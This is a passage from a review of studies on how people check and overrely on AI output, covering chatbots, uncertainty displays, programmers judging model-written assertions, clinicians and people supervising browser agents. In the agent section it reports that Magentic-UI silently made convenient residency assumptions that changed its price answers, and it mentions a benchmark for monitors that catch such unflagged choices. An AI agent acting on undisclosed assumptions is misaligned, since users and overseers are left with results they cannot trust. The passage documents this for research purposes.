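P14's remark was true of people in general, who relied more on answers with explanations. But explanations made them more likely to accept wrong answers as well as correct ones, which could not have been learned from P14's remark. Sources without an explanation made people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

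When Theta gave no support, people accepted more wrong answers than correct ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible. Many participants probably agreed with Theta because they already believed the same thing. The experiment did not record their first answers, so the 78.2% overstates how often they relied on Theta. The differences between columns are better evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned explanations and sources.

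Some of the questions are also debatable. One asks whether our eyes have more than a million moving parts. The researchers scored "yes" as correct, but they admit in their explanation that the individual components may not count as moving parts. A participant who rejected "yes" might have had a good reason.

Whether to show explanations depends partly on how often the assistant is right. If people accept correct and wrong answers at the rates in the table, and the assistant is right with probability *q*, they would answer correctly with probability 0.734*q* + 0.318(1 − *q*) when shown only sources, and 0.799*q* + 0.231(1 − *q*) when shown both sources and explanations. Showing both is better when *q* is above about 57%. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, people would get 74% of the questions right with both and 69% with sources alone, but they would also accept more of its errors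 with both. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if the assistant were more accurate, which the experiment did not test.

The evidence on inconsistencies is weaker. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share just under half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the self-contradictory wrong answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones. But they may have accepted fewer of the self-contradictory answers because they knew more about the subjects of those questions. A fairer test would randomly assign people to see the same explanation with or without the contradiction.

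Even so, people accepted about 70% of the answers that contradicted themselves. The experiment can't show how many people missed the contradiction and how many saw it but accepted the answer anyway. One participant wrote, "213 isn't two thirds of 430," as a follow-up question to Theta, but of 200 follow-up questions that the researchers analysed, only 1.5% pointed out an inconsistency. Participants who thought aloud while reading the Brazil answer might reveal more, for example by reading out both populations without comparing them.

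When a source was available, participants opened one in 63.8% of cases in the think-aloud study but only 25.8% in the experiment, where 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. Kim and colleagues suggest reactivity as one possible cause. In the think-aloud study, which took place over video calls, participants had often asked for the sources themselves and a researcher was watching, which may also have contributed. Whatever the cause, a think-aloud study is a poor basis for estimating how often people check sources in ordinary use.

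When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so many people who opened one still missed or disbelieved the information that would have corrected them.

### Readers who were told to look for doubt

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied longer texts, where an error may be one detail among dozens. Twelve daily chatbot users each read a biography, an account of an event and a scientific explanation, all written by Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Most people in a pilot study were familiar with the topics, but few knew them in detail. As they read, participants highlighted anything that seemed uncertain, inaccurate or worth checking. They explained each mark aloud, including what they might do about it.

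Exact dates, numbers and names in the text made readers suspicious, as did vague wording, too many details packed together, and statements that seemed to conflict. Readers also doubted claims that clashed with what they knew, and often distrusted whole passages on subjects they knew little about. Some questioned certain things because of their beliefs about where language models go wrong, such as inventing precise details, and some because of their own reading habits.

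A cue that suggests an error can appear in a correct text. P2 asked why a text described something as first detected in 1968 when it had already been observed in 1054. If the subject was the Crab Nebula, as the dates suggest, both dates could be correct, because astronomers saw the supernova that created it in 1054 and discovered the pulsar at its centre in 1968. A study would have to check the text before counting P2's doubt as a success.

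Readers planned to check only some of what they had marked. They would search the web for names and dates, because this is quick, and ask the model to clarify vague passages. P6 was willing to leave a doubtful point unresolved if it made little difference to understanding the text. These were only plans, and readers might have checked less if they had needed to do the work.

The instruction to look for doubtful passages probably influenced what readers in this study found. They often treated precise detail as a reason for suspicion, whereas participants in the study by Kim and colleagues, who wanted an answer to a question, tended to treat supporting detail as a reason to rely on ChatGPT. The texts and tasks also differed, so the instruction may not be the whole cause, but someone following it will examine details they would otherwise accept.

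The readers' task was much like that of the drivers who had to report every hazard. P2 found it difficult and said at one point, "I was not sure whether I was actually uncertain about this part." A highlight may mark a doubt the reader would have had anyway, or one that arose only because the reader was looking for something to mark. The highlights show what people can question when asked, so they can't be used to establish what people would notice unprompted.

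A later part of the same project gives more evidence that prompting matters. Mei and colleagues built a tool, also called U-Lens, that marks doubtful passages and suggests how to check them. Eighteen new participants tried it alongside a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Thirteen said U-Lens drew their attention to facts they would normally have assumed were correct, such as a person's birthplace. They were guessing what they would otherwise have done, but their comments suggest that readers accept many such details without question.

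Marking some passages can also draw attention away from others. One participant said they would never check a factual error in a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. With U-Lens, participants used fewer of their five checks on correct statements (0.13 on average, against 1.75 with the simpler display), but their judgements after checking were not significantly more accurate (72.5% against 62.5%).

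To study whether people notice errors unprompted, researchers could ask one group to think aloud while doing an ordinary task, such as summarising a chat answer for a colleague. The instructions would not mention errors. A second group would read the same answer and highlight doubtful passages. If the second group often marked a false date and the first group never mentioned it, readers can doubt the date when asked to look for problems but may not normally question it. The researchers would still need to check whether the first group's summaries included the date, because some readers might doubt it silently and leave it out.

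### Uncertainty displays and the decision to check

An assistant can also display its own uncertainty, but a more detailed display does not necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from answers that a language model had written in advance. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search Google in a panel beside it. The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays:

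- no information about uncertainty;
- one uncertainty score for the whole answer;
- a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, with a score for each;
- the text of the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

The diagram reduced checking but did not increase agreement with the model. People who saw it opened links for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and they searched the web less often (24.7% against 34.2%). Red shading did not significantly change how often people checked, but it raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. The increase was similar for correct and wrong answers, so the shading did not help people tell them apart.

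Neither display significantly changed people's accuracy. All four groups answered 62% to 66% of the questions correctly, which suggests that checking helped little on these questions. One participant reported checking answers carefully and being very confident, but got only half right. Skipping a check may therefore have been sensible, so the drop in checking is not in itself evidence of automation bias.

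The experiment also can't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays differed in other ways. The whole-answer score and the diagram used the model's statements about its uncertainty, while the shading used the probability the model assigned to each word. The diagram also laid out the arguments, so people may have checked less because the answer was easier to follow. Villavicencio and colleagues chose methods that suited each display, which makes the comparison realistic.

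After the last question, participants wrote about why they had or had not checked. Among those who saw uncertainty information, 21 had not checked: 12 with the diagram, 5 with the single score and 4 with the shading. Some trusted the model ("AI was enough"). Others were satisfied with its answer, including one who wrote that "the AI tool summarized all key information."

These comments have the weaknesses of any explanation that people give afterwards, and each covers eight questions at once. "I trusted the AI" could describe deference, or it could be shorthand for finding checking too much trouble. Participants also saw only one display each, so only the comparison between groups, not their own comments, could reveal that they would have checked more without the diagram.

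Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. Thinking aloud would be a good way to investigate this. A participant who says "this claim is only 10% uncertain, so that's fine" is using the scores to decide, while one who reads the arguments and never mentions the scores may just find the explanation persuasive. Some participants wrote that a score near 50% or a lot of red words had made them want to check. They may well be right about their own behaviour, even though neither display clearly increased checking overall.

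### When "I don't know" disappears

People who doubt an AI's answer can also say they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro report five experiments in which people almost never did this when advice was available. The researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Some had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that nearly always got these questions wrong. In three of the experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for saying "I don't know".

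| Experiment | People | AI advice | "I don't know", no payment: without AI → with AI | "I don't know", with payment: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | Live, on request | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b | 310 | Saved, on request | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2 | 812 | Saved, on request | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3 | 843 | Saved, on request | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4 | 853 | Saved, always visible | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

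Advice made people answer more questions but get fewer right. Across the last three experiments, the share of correct answers without payment fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when people had advice. In Experiment 2, mean confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. Payment made people ask for advice less often and improved their accuracy when advice was available, but it restored few of the "I don't know" answers. People with both advice and payment in Experiment 2 answered 17% of the questions correctly and about 81% wrongly. Under the payment rule, they lost roughly 6 cents per question on average, a worse result than if they had declined every question.

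Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had chosen questions the model would fail. With equal rewards and penalties, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so someone who expected the AI to be right three times out of four would have been sensible to copy it. The experiments are strong evidence of overreliance, but they don't show how much of it was automation bias. The fall in correct answers points more towards automation bias, since some people must have given up an answer they would have got right alone.

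Thinking aloud could show whether those people had an answer of their own before they gave the AI's. One participant might say "I'm sure it was green" and then type the AI's answer, while another might never try to remember the film. Both would look the same in the data. Speech could also reveal doubt that the scoring missed, because tentative guesses such as "green?" counted as answers. Someone who typed "green" might have said "no idea, I'll put what it says." The high confidence ratings in Experiment 2 suggest that such doubt was not typical, but the average could hide a minority who were unsure.

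The researchers suggest three possible causes: people trust the AI, having an answer to hand makes them feel they have less to lose by committing to one, or fluent text prevents the uncertainty that would make them pause. "It'll know this" would suggest trust, and "I might as well put something" would suggest a feeling of having less to lose. The effect of fluency would be harder to detect from what people say, since those who felt no uncertainty would not mention any. Researchers could test it by giving people the same wrong answer in smooth or awkward wording. A screen recording would also show whether participants looked for the answer elsewhere, which the experiments did not track.

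A think-aloud study would need comparison groups that don't think aloud, because measuring confidence may already have affected these results. In Experiment 2, which asked for a confidence rating after every question, people with neither AI nor payment said "I don't know" only 17% of the time, compared with 32% to 44% in the other experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the ratings encouraged guessing and dropped them from Experiment 3. Thinking aloud might also change how readily people admit that they don't know, particularly in front of a researcher.

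If AI advice affected people thinking aloud as strongly as it affected participants in Experiment 1a, a study of about 20 people with advice and 20 without would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Testing whether thinking aloud makes the effect stronger or weaker would take many more people.

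## How programmers and clinicians check AI output

Programmers and clinicians usually have some of the evidence they need to check an AI's answer in front of them, in the code or the patient's records, whereas someone who has forgotten a film has to look elsewhere to check an answer about it. Recordings of programmers and clinicians at work can therefore show whether and how they check answers.

### Judging AI-written assertions

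An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and stops the program with an error if the condition is false. Programmers use assertions to test other code, and language models can write them. Model-written assertions only help if the programmer can recognise bad ones, which may raise errors about code that works. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, could recognise bad assertions.

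One function in the experiment takes two lists and returns the values they have in common, sorted and without repeats. A language model wrote an assertion for it which, with clearer variable names, looks like this:

```
assert result == sorted([v for v in first if v in second and result.count(v) == 1])
```

The assertion goes through the first list and keeps each value that is also in the second list and appears exactly once in the result. It then checks that the result equals the values it kept. If the first list is [1, 1, 2] and the second is [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion keeps both 1s from the first list, compares the result with [1, 1] and raises an error. The last condition only counts values in the result, so it doesn't remove repeats from the first list, although it looks as if it does.

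Only 10% of the programmers who judged this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function recognised that it was right. Trying the examples in the function's documentation would not have helped, because neither has a repeated value in the first list, so the faulty assertion passes both.

Each programmer judged a set of ten assertions, balanced between correct and incorrect ones.

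| Assertion | Verdict | Share of verdicts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepted | 74% | 103.4 seconds |
| Correct | Rejected | 26% | 108.4 seconds |
| Incorrect | Rejected | 49% | 123.0 seconds |
| Incorrect | Accepted | 51% | 97.1 seconds |

Programmers rated their confidence at about 4 on a 0-to-5 scale in all four cases, so they were about as sure of their wrong verdicts as their right ones. Neither programming experience nor experience writing assertions predicted who did better.

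If programmers judged assertions this way at work, their reviews would achieve little. Suppose that 10 out of 100 assertions are wrong. Programmers would approve about 5 of the wrong ones and 67 of the correct ones, and reject the other 23 correct ones. The share of wrong assertions would fall only from 10% before review to 7% of those approved.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest two reasons why programmers accepted so many wrong assertions. Programmers may be inclined to accept AI output, or finding a fault may be harder than confirming that there isn't one. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every assertion came from a language model. Programmers may also have rejected some assertions because they defined correctness differently from the researchers, who counted an assertion as correct if it never failed on working code, even if it missed many faults. The correct assertion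 for the list function would also accept an empty result. Programmers rated completeness separately, which should have reduced this confusion.

The experiment was originally designed to test comments, the plain-English notes that accompany code. Some assertions had no comment, while others had one that was exact, stricter than the assertion, less strict, or wrong. Comments did not improve accuracy overall, and even exact ones gave no significant benefit.

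Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions, such as the ban on repeats, did some harm. Programmers were less accurate with these under-specified comments than with exact ones (odds ratio 0.58), though the evidence for this is fairly weak (*p* = 0.037). They were more confident than with no comment at all (4.25 against 3.99), but they took longer (about 112 seconds against 94) and were right less often (54.3% of the time against 62.7%). The researchers describe this difference in accuracy as anecdotal. Still, a short, plausible summary seems to have made people feel they understood the code better than they did.

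### What programmers said while they checked

Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each, which gave 50 judgements. The researchers chose the three functions where the experiment had found the largest differences in accuracy between correct and incorrect assertions, and the two where it had found the smallest. Each programmer saw three incorrect assertions and two correct ones, all with exact comments. The researchers identified five ways of checking the assertions.

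| Strategy | What the programmer did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clause comparison | Matched parts of the assertion to parts of the function or its description | "it's entirely missing the integer criterion" |
| Logic walk-through | Followed the data through the assertion step by step | "return whatever the maximum value is in that valid range" |
| Positive example | Tried a case that the assertion accepts | "Empty list, that would be fine." |
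| Negative example | Tried a case that the assertion rejects | "this assertion would fail" |
| Intuition | Judged by overall impression | "maybe I'm missing some subtle detail, but it sounds correct" |

Programmers used intuition in 12 judgements, and 7 of these were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. Intuition may have caused some of these mistakes, but it could also be a sign that an assertion was difficult. Programmers relied on it alone in just three cases, and they may have fallen back on "it sounds correct" when other checks had failed to settle the matter. Two researchers coded one participant's transcript together, and one of them then coded the other nine, so the intuition category also depends heavily on one person's reading of the transcripts.

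How programmers used negative examples may help explain the experiment. They used them in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, and in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a suspicion that another strategy had raised. A reader has little reason to suspect the faulty list assertion. The documentation asks for values that are sorted, unique and common to both lists, and each requirement seems to have a matching part in the code. A programmer who compared the documentation with the code phrase by phrase could easily approve the assertion.

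P10 was one exception, saying that an assertion "seems right" and then adding "let me think if I can break this". The assertion was correct, although only 18% of the people who judged it in the experiment had recognised this.

Programmers in the experiment took 26 seconds longer when they caught a wrong assertion than when they accepted one. The remarks suggest that they may have spent some of that extra time confirming an error they already suspected, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that those who accepted a wrong assertion should have taken more time.

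However, the ten programmers barely showed the weakness that the sessions were meant to explain. They were right in 39 of 50 cases (78%), while people in the experiment would have averaged about 56% on the same five functions with the same mix of correct and incorrect assertions. The gap is wider for incorrect assertions. The ten rejected 29 assertions and made 11 mistakes, so they caught 24 of the 30 incorrect ones (80%) and wrongly rejected 5 of the 20 correct ones. People in the experiment caught an average of 49% of the incorrect assertions for these functions.

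Speaking may have made the ten more careful, as research on reactivity suggests, but the study doesn't isolate that effect. The ten were different people from those in the experiment and worked in a different setting, nine of them had more than five years' experience, and all their comments were exact. The experiment's figures for each function also come from only about a dozen people per assertion. A silent group doing the same five tasks would have made the comparison much more useful.

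The comments in the sessions were all exact, so the recordings also can't show why under-specified comments made people in the experiment more confident. Someone might have skipped the code after reading the comment, or read both without noticing that a condition was missing.

The assertions came from older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Kaufman and colleagues expect the results to carry over to newer models because they were testing people, not models. This expectation is reasonable for the checking strategies but less so for the percentages, since newer models may make fewer mistakes, and ones that are harder to spot. The tasks were also small. A developer who supervises a coding agent may have to review changes across many files, where comparing every clause is much less practical.

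### Confidence in one's own checks

The researchers in the experiment knew which assertions were wrong, but scientists who use AI to write code often have no known answer to check against, because they are running the analysis to find out something new. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) examines how these scientists decide that the code is good enough. In a 2025 survey, mostly of people at US universities, 527 researchers each described one task they had done with an AI tool and how they had judged the output. More than half mentioned running the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person.

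The researchers also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in the tool, in their ability to do the task without it, and in their ability to evaluate its output. Confidence in evaluating the output rose with confidence in the tool (*r* = 0.33) and with confidence in doing the task alone (*r* = 0.30), but was almost unrelated to the number of different checks they reported (*r* = 0.05). Confidence in the tool was unrelated to confidence in working alone, so the pattern isn't just due to some people giving high ratings to everything.

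This could mean that people who trust the tool need fewer checks to feel sure of its work. But the number of checks is a crude measure of how well someone checked. A calculation by hand may be a better check than running the code and glancing at the output, and some people will have written "I ran it" without mentioning that they also compared the numbers with what they expected. One respondent admitted, "I guess I am frequently running untested code", but others may have overstated how careful they were.

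Some of the confidence also seems well placed. Respondents were more confident about evaluating charts than other output, and less confident about evaluating bug fixes. One said of plots, "I probably accept it immediately." Looking at the plot is a good check if the request was to thicken a line, but if the code also had to filter the data first, the plot could look fine and still be wrong. The survey can't show how often this happened because nobody checked the respondents' code.

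Most respondents were not using agents that can run and repair code on their own. O'Brien and colleagues expect that studying how scientists check such agents will require watching the scientists work.

People can remember details more easily when they watch a recording of their work than when they answer a survey. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), 76 developers did a programming task, then watched their own screen recordings and divided them into intervals. They labelled each interval with what they had intended to do, what they did, which tools they used and how they felt. Developers with AI assistants focused more on evaluating and verifying code than those without. But the groups also differed in experience with AI, because the researchers put people who rarely or never used it for programming in the group without it. And even when the labels show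 that a developer was verifying something, they may not show what made the developer doubt it.

### Clinicians and advice on sepsis

A programmer can prove an assertion wrong with one counterexample, but doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often can't tell even afterwards whether a different treatment would have worked better. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied 24 intensive care clinicians as they thought aloud about four real patients' records. The clinicians had to decide whether to change each patient's intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). For three of the patients, they saw advice from a model trained on past cases (not a language model).

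The clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they did not. These figures suggest that the advice made little difference, but the recordings revealed four quite different responses:

- Seven clinicians ignored the advice in every decision, though it sometimes made them less sure of their own plan.
- Twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the advice on fluids but not on vasopressors, or by delaying part of it.
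- Three followed the advice completely when they were unsure and ignored it otherwise.
- Two accepted at least part of it every time.

If a study recorded only whether clinicians fully agreed with the AI, it would count most of the negotiated decisions as rejections. Clinicians also gave reasons for agreeing that are hard to call automation bias. Without the AI, P3 would have tried fluids, but was willing to follow its advice because "it's a coin toss anyway". Clinicians ignored the advice in 21 decisions. In 3 of these, they never mentioned it, so the recordings can't show how much of it they took in.

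The study can't measure overreliance because its cases had no agreed right answers. The researchers chose cases where the model's advice differed from what most clinicians had done. A clinician who followed that advice may have made a mistake or improved the patient's care.

The successor study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, shows why researchers should compare groups as well as listen to what people say. For one patient, 12 of the 19 physicians whose AI display mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) considered giving them, compared with one of the six who saw no AI display. One physician, P13, acknowledged that they might not otherwise have thought of diuretics. In many other cases, though, physicians agreed with something the AI had shown but denied that it had influenced them. The researchers did not count these as cases where the AI had confirmed the physician's view. As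 Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study showed, such denials are weak evidence that the AI had no influence.

### Physicians and language models

Recent evidence on physicians who use language models comes mainly from scores, ratings and interviews. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from mid-2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations.

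The abstract attributes the difference to automation bias, but the design can't establish this. One group had correct advice on all six cases, while the other had it on only three. If both groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed advice scored about 62% on the other three (2 × 73.3 − 84.9). They might have scored the same without advice. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how much of the difference came from wrong advice misleading physicians and how much from the lack of correct advice.

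The scores also can't show what the physicians noticed. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. Some may therefore never have seen the flawed advice. Others may have doubted it but run out of time.

A follow-up trial has the same limitation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The warnings helped, but a physician who rejects a diagnosis because the light is red may be deferring to a different set of models.

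*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* compared physicians who pasted in a whole case, pasted parts of it, wrote a summary or typed short queries. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores. The researchers suggest that how physicians interpret the output may matter more, but chat logs don't record this.

Physicians' statements in interviews are not a reliable substitute either. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, one participant said of an AI's answer, "I would never simply adopt it". Three others recalled cases where AI output had risked strongly influencing them.

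*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) came closer to recording how physicians interpreted a signal. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI answer with its sources. They rated whether each source supported the AI answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

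In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer and the AI had a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

Changing an answer because a source supported the AI was often sensible, even though it led to mistakes in these 15 cases. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one source supported the AI, its answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they thought none did. It is also unclear from the ratings whether a source persuaded the physician or a physician already leaning towards the AI's answer read the source more generously.

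Asking the physicians to rate every source also encouraged them to read the sources, which people may not do unprompted. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source.

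## How people supervise agents

A programmer judging one assertion can see all of it on the screen, but an agent may visit dozens of pages or change many files before it answers, and a sign that something went wrong could appear at any point. Users may see that sign for a few seconds if they watch the run, or have to search a long trace for it if they return at the end. A participant (P8) told Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues that after missing something, "it's hard for me to go back." *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, similarly found that the reasoning an agent displays helps only if users can keep up with it and understand it.

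The sign may also concern an assumption, which is harder to check than a fact. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that a family lived in Washington State when it looked up prices at the Seattle Children's Museum, but that they lived elsewhere when it looked up prices at the Seattle Aquarium. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website makes residents tick a box, so the agent seems to have chosen the easier option each time. The aquarium price it found would be wrong for a family from Seattle, although nothing on the page is false. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitors can find choices like this, which affect the result but were never pointed out to the user by the agent.

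### Twelve people and a browser agent

In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues encouraged the twelve participants to think aloud while running the pizza, tuna and aquarium tasks simultaneously. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical problems, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten tuna searches and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

People could notice a problem in the aquarium task and still end up without a correct answer, so the ten wrong answers don't show that ten people overlooked something. Three of the six people whose agent guessed the youth price noticed the guess. Three participants noticed that the aquarium's prices vary by day, but each wanted a different calculation, using an average, the highest price or the weekend price. The two participants who noticed the assumption about residency asked for resident prices, and the agent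 could not satisfy both requests.

P9 gave the study's clearest example of dismissing a signal by trusting the agent after seeing that it was on an unofficial website. P9 also said that using this site "kinda defeats the point", so P9 understood that the web address mattered.

P9 may have gone ahead because the other tasks were a distraction, because a wrong price had no consequences when P9 wasn't really buying passes, or because an unofficial site can still have the right price. Researchers could give some participants only the aquarium task and pay them for a correct answer. If participants who noticed the unofficial site still accepted the answer, deference to the agent would be a more likely explanation.

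Two other participants voiced concerns about what the agent was doing but chose not to check. The researchers picked out revealing quotes instead of coding every signal, so the study can't show how often people dismissed the signals they noticed.

### A process that looks reasonable

In the second study, twelve participants thought aloud while they reviewed tasks that the agent had already finished. Eight of them had taken part in the first study. They decided whether each answer was correct, with "insufficient information" as a third option, and wrote down why. Alongside the full trace, they saw one of three summaries:

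- a flowchart of the agent's main steps;
- a short written explanation with links to screenshots (the citation display);
- a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions (the specification display).

| Display | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 427 seconds |
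| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 542 seconds |

The specification display looks best, but each display had its own tasks, and only two of those had wrong answers. One unusually easy or difficult task could explain much of the difference. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer agents may make fewer mistakes or different ones.

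Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable", and another that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A sensible process can still produce a wrong answer if one step fails. In the aquarium task, for example, an agent could sensibly plan to find each ticket price, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the cost of annual passes, but then guess one of the prices.

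Participants wrote these justifications after reaching a verdict, so they may not describe what persuaded them. Some participants gave the same reason for accepting correct answers, and others found errors because the process lacked a step. The low score for the flowchart, which emphasized the process most, suggests that a neat overview of the steps makes errors easier to miss. To test this properly, researchers would need to show the same runs in all three displays.

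The summaries could also repeat the agent's own mistakes. The researchers wrote them by hand but followed the agent's trace even where it was wrong. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a tick, and a participant who relied on that tick was relying on the agent's own report.

### Surer, but no better at finding errors

The third study tested a display that linked the checklist directly to the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants used the old display for four answers and the new one for the other four. They did not have to think aloud, so the findings about confidence come from 1-to-7 ratings.

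Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 right verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The gain came from the correct answers, as participants rejected two of them with the old display and none with the new one. The new display therefore doesn't appear to have helped participants find more errors.

When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. When they missed an error, their confidence that the answer was right averaged 4.82 with the new display and 3.64 with the old one. Both results are uncertain. The 95% interval for the time difference includes zero, and the interval for the confidence difference runs from almost no effect to a very large one (0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations).

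Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have made people more confident. One participant complained that a tick made the agent seem "100% confident". Participants also tended to check the parts that were easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A correct sum could have reassured someone about an answer that used the wrong price. If participants had thought aloud, researchers could have looked for the moment each person became sure and seen what that person had just checked.

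### When the standard of correctness moves

People often change what they want from an agent while it works, which makes these sessions harder to score. Five participants in the first study added items to their restaurant order after seeing the menu. Another participant, P8, asked for a comparison of several restaurants when the original restaurant's website had problems. The researchers adjusted their scoring to match these changes.

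This affects how to classify P5's order. If the pizza was one of the two items in the cart, the agent had done what P5 first asked and failed only with the side dishes that P5 later added to the request.

Users can also lower their standards. P1, who accepted five of the six tuna recipes, may have wanted only a few all along, or may have settled for fewer to avoid more work. The researchers also had to decide what was good enough. They counted five of the ten tuna searches as wrong, but three others seemed reasonable to them despite missing some recipes. Under a strict reading of "all the appetizers", nine of the ten searches failed, including P1's.

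To check whether users change their standards, researchers can ask them to write down what the result must include before the agent starts and again just before they judge it, then score the result against both versions. If P1 had first written "every tuna appetizer" and later "a few good recipes", the standard would have fallen after the search began. A recording could show whether this happened before or after P1 noticed the missing recipe. Writing down requirements may make people stricter, so researchers should ask only some participants to do it.

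Allowing for changes in users' standards makes a study fairer, but it can also hide overreliance, because users can decide afterwards that a wrong answer is good enough. Researchers should therefore give more weight to changes that users explain by something they learned, such as P8's discovery that the restaurant's website was not working, than to changes that merely match the agent's output.

### New users and stalled agents

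The participants in those three studies worked for a large technology firm and had at least some familiarity with agents. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) observed 31 people who had never used an agent, though most used chatbots often. Participants spent 20 minutes on each of two tasks with Operator, an agent from OpenAI, or Manus, a similar product. The possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

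Participants thought aloud, and the interviewer periodically asked what they thought was happening, what they expected next and how they judged the agent's progress. These questions reveal how people understand an agent, but they also draw out thoughts people would not voice unprompted. The interviewer also asked about progress when the agent got stuck, which may have alerted some participants to a problem.

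Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, such as a website's bot detection blocking the agent. Operator usually froze without showing an error message, and many users did not realise anything had gone wrong. Others blamed an incompatible website, their computer's security settings or themselves. One participant said, "I didn't realize it was failing," and attributed this to not knowing the platform.

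That comment is better evidence of a missed signal than silence would be, although the participant may have misremembered or wanted to avoid embarrassment. It also shows that a frozen screen can be ambiguous for a beginner, who doesn't know how long the agent normally takes.

Users also misunderstood requests from the agent. While making slides, Operator repeatedly asked people to press "Take Over" so that they could sign in to Google Slides and then hand back control. One participant thought the agent wanted them to make the slides themselves and objected, "you're throwing the job back at me". Someone with this misunderstanding could abandon a run that was going well. Researchers could see from a log that the user had not pressed the button, but not what the user thought it did.

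Manus, by contrast, showed too much. Its detailed action log formatted important and routine steps the same way, and participants found it equally hard to read whether they wanted progress updates or only the result.

Shome and colleagues show how beginners misread an agent's progress, but not how often they accept its mistakes. The researchers did not plant errors or score the accuracy of the results, and a holiday plan or slide deck has no single correct version. Operator has since become part of ChatGPT's agent, so some of the specific problems they found may no longer exist.

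### Four shortcuts that developers describe

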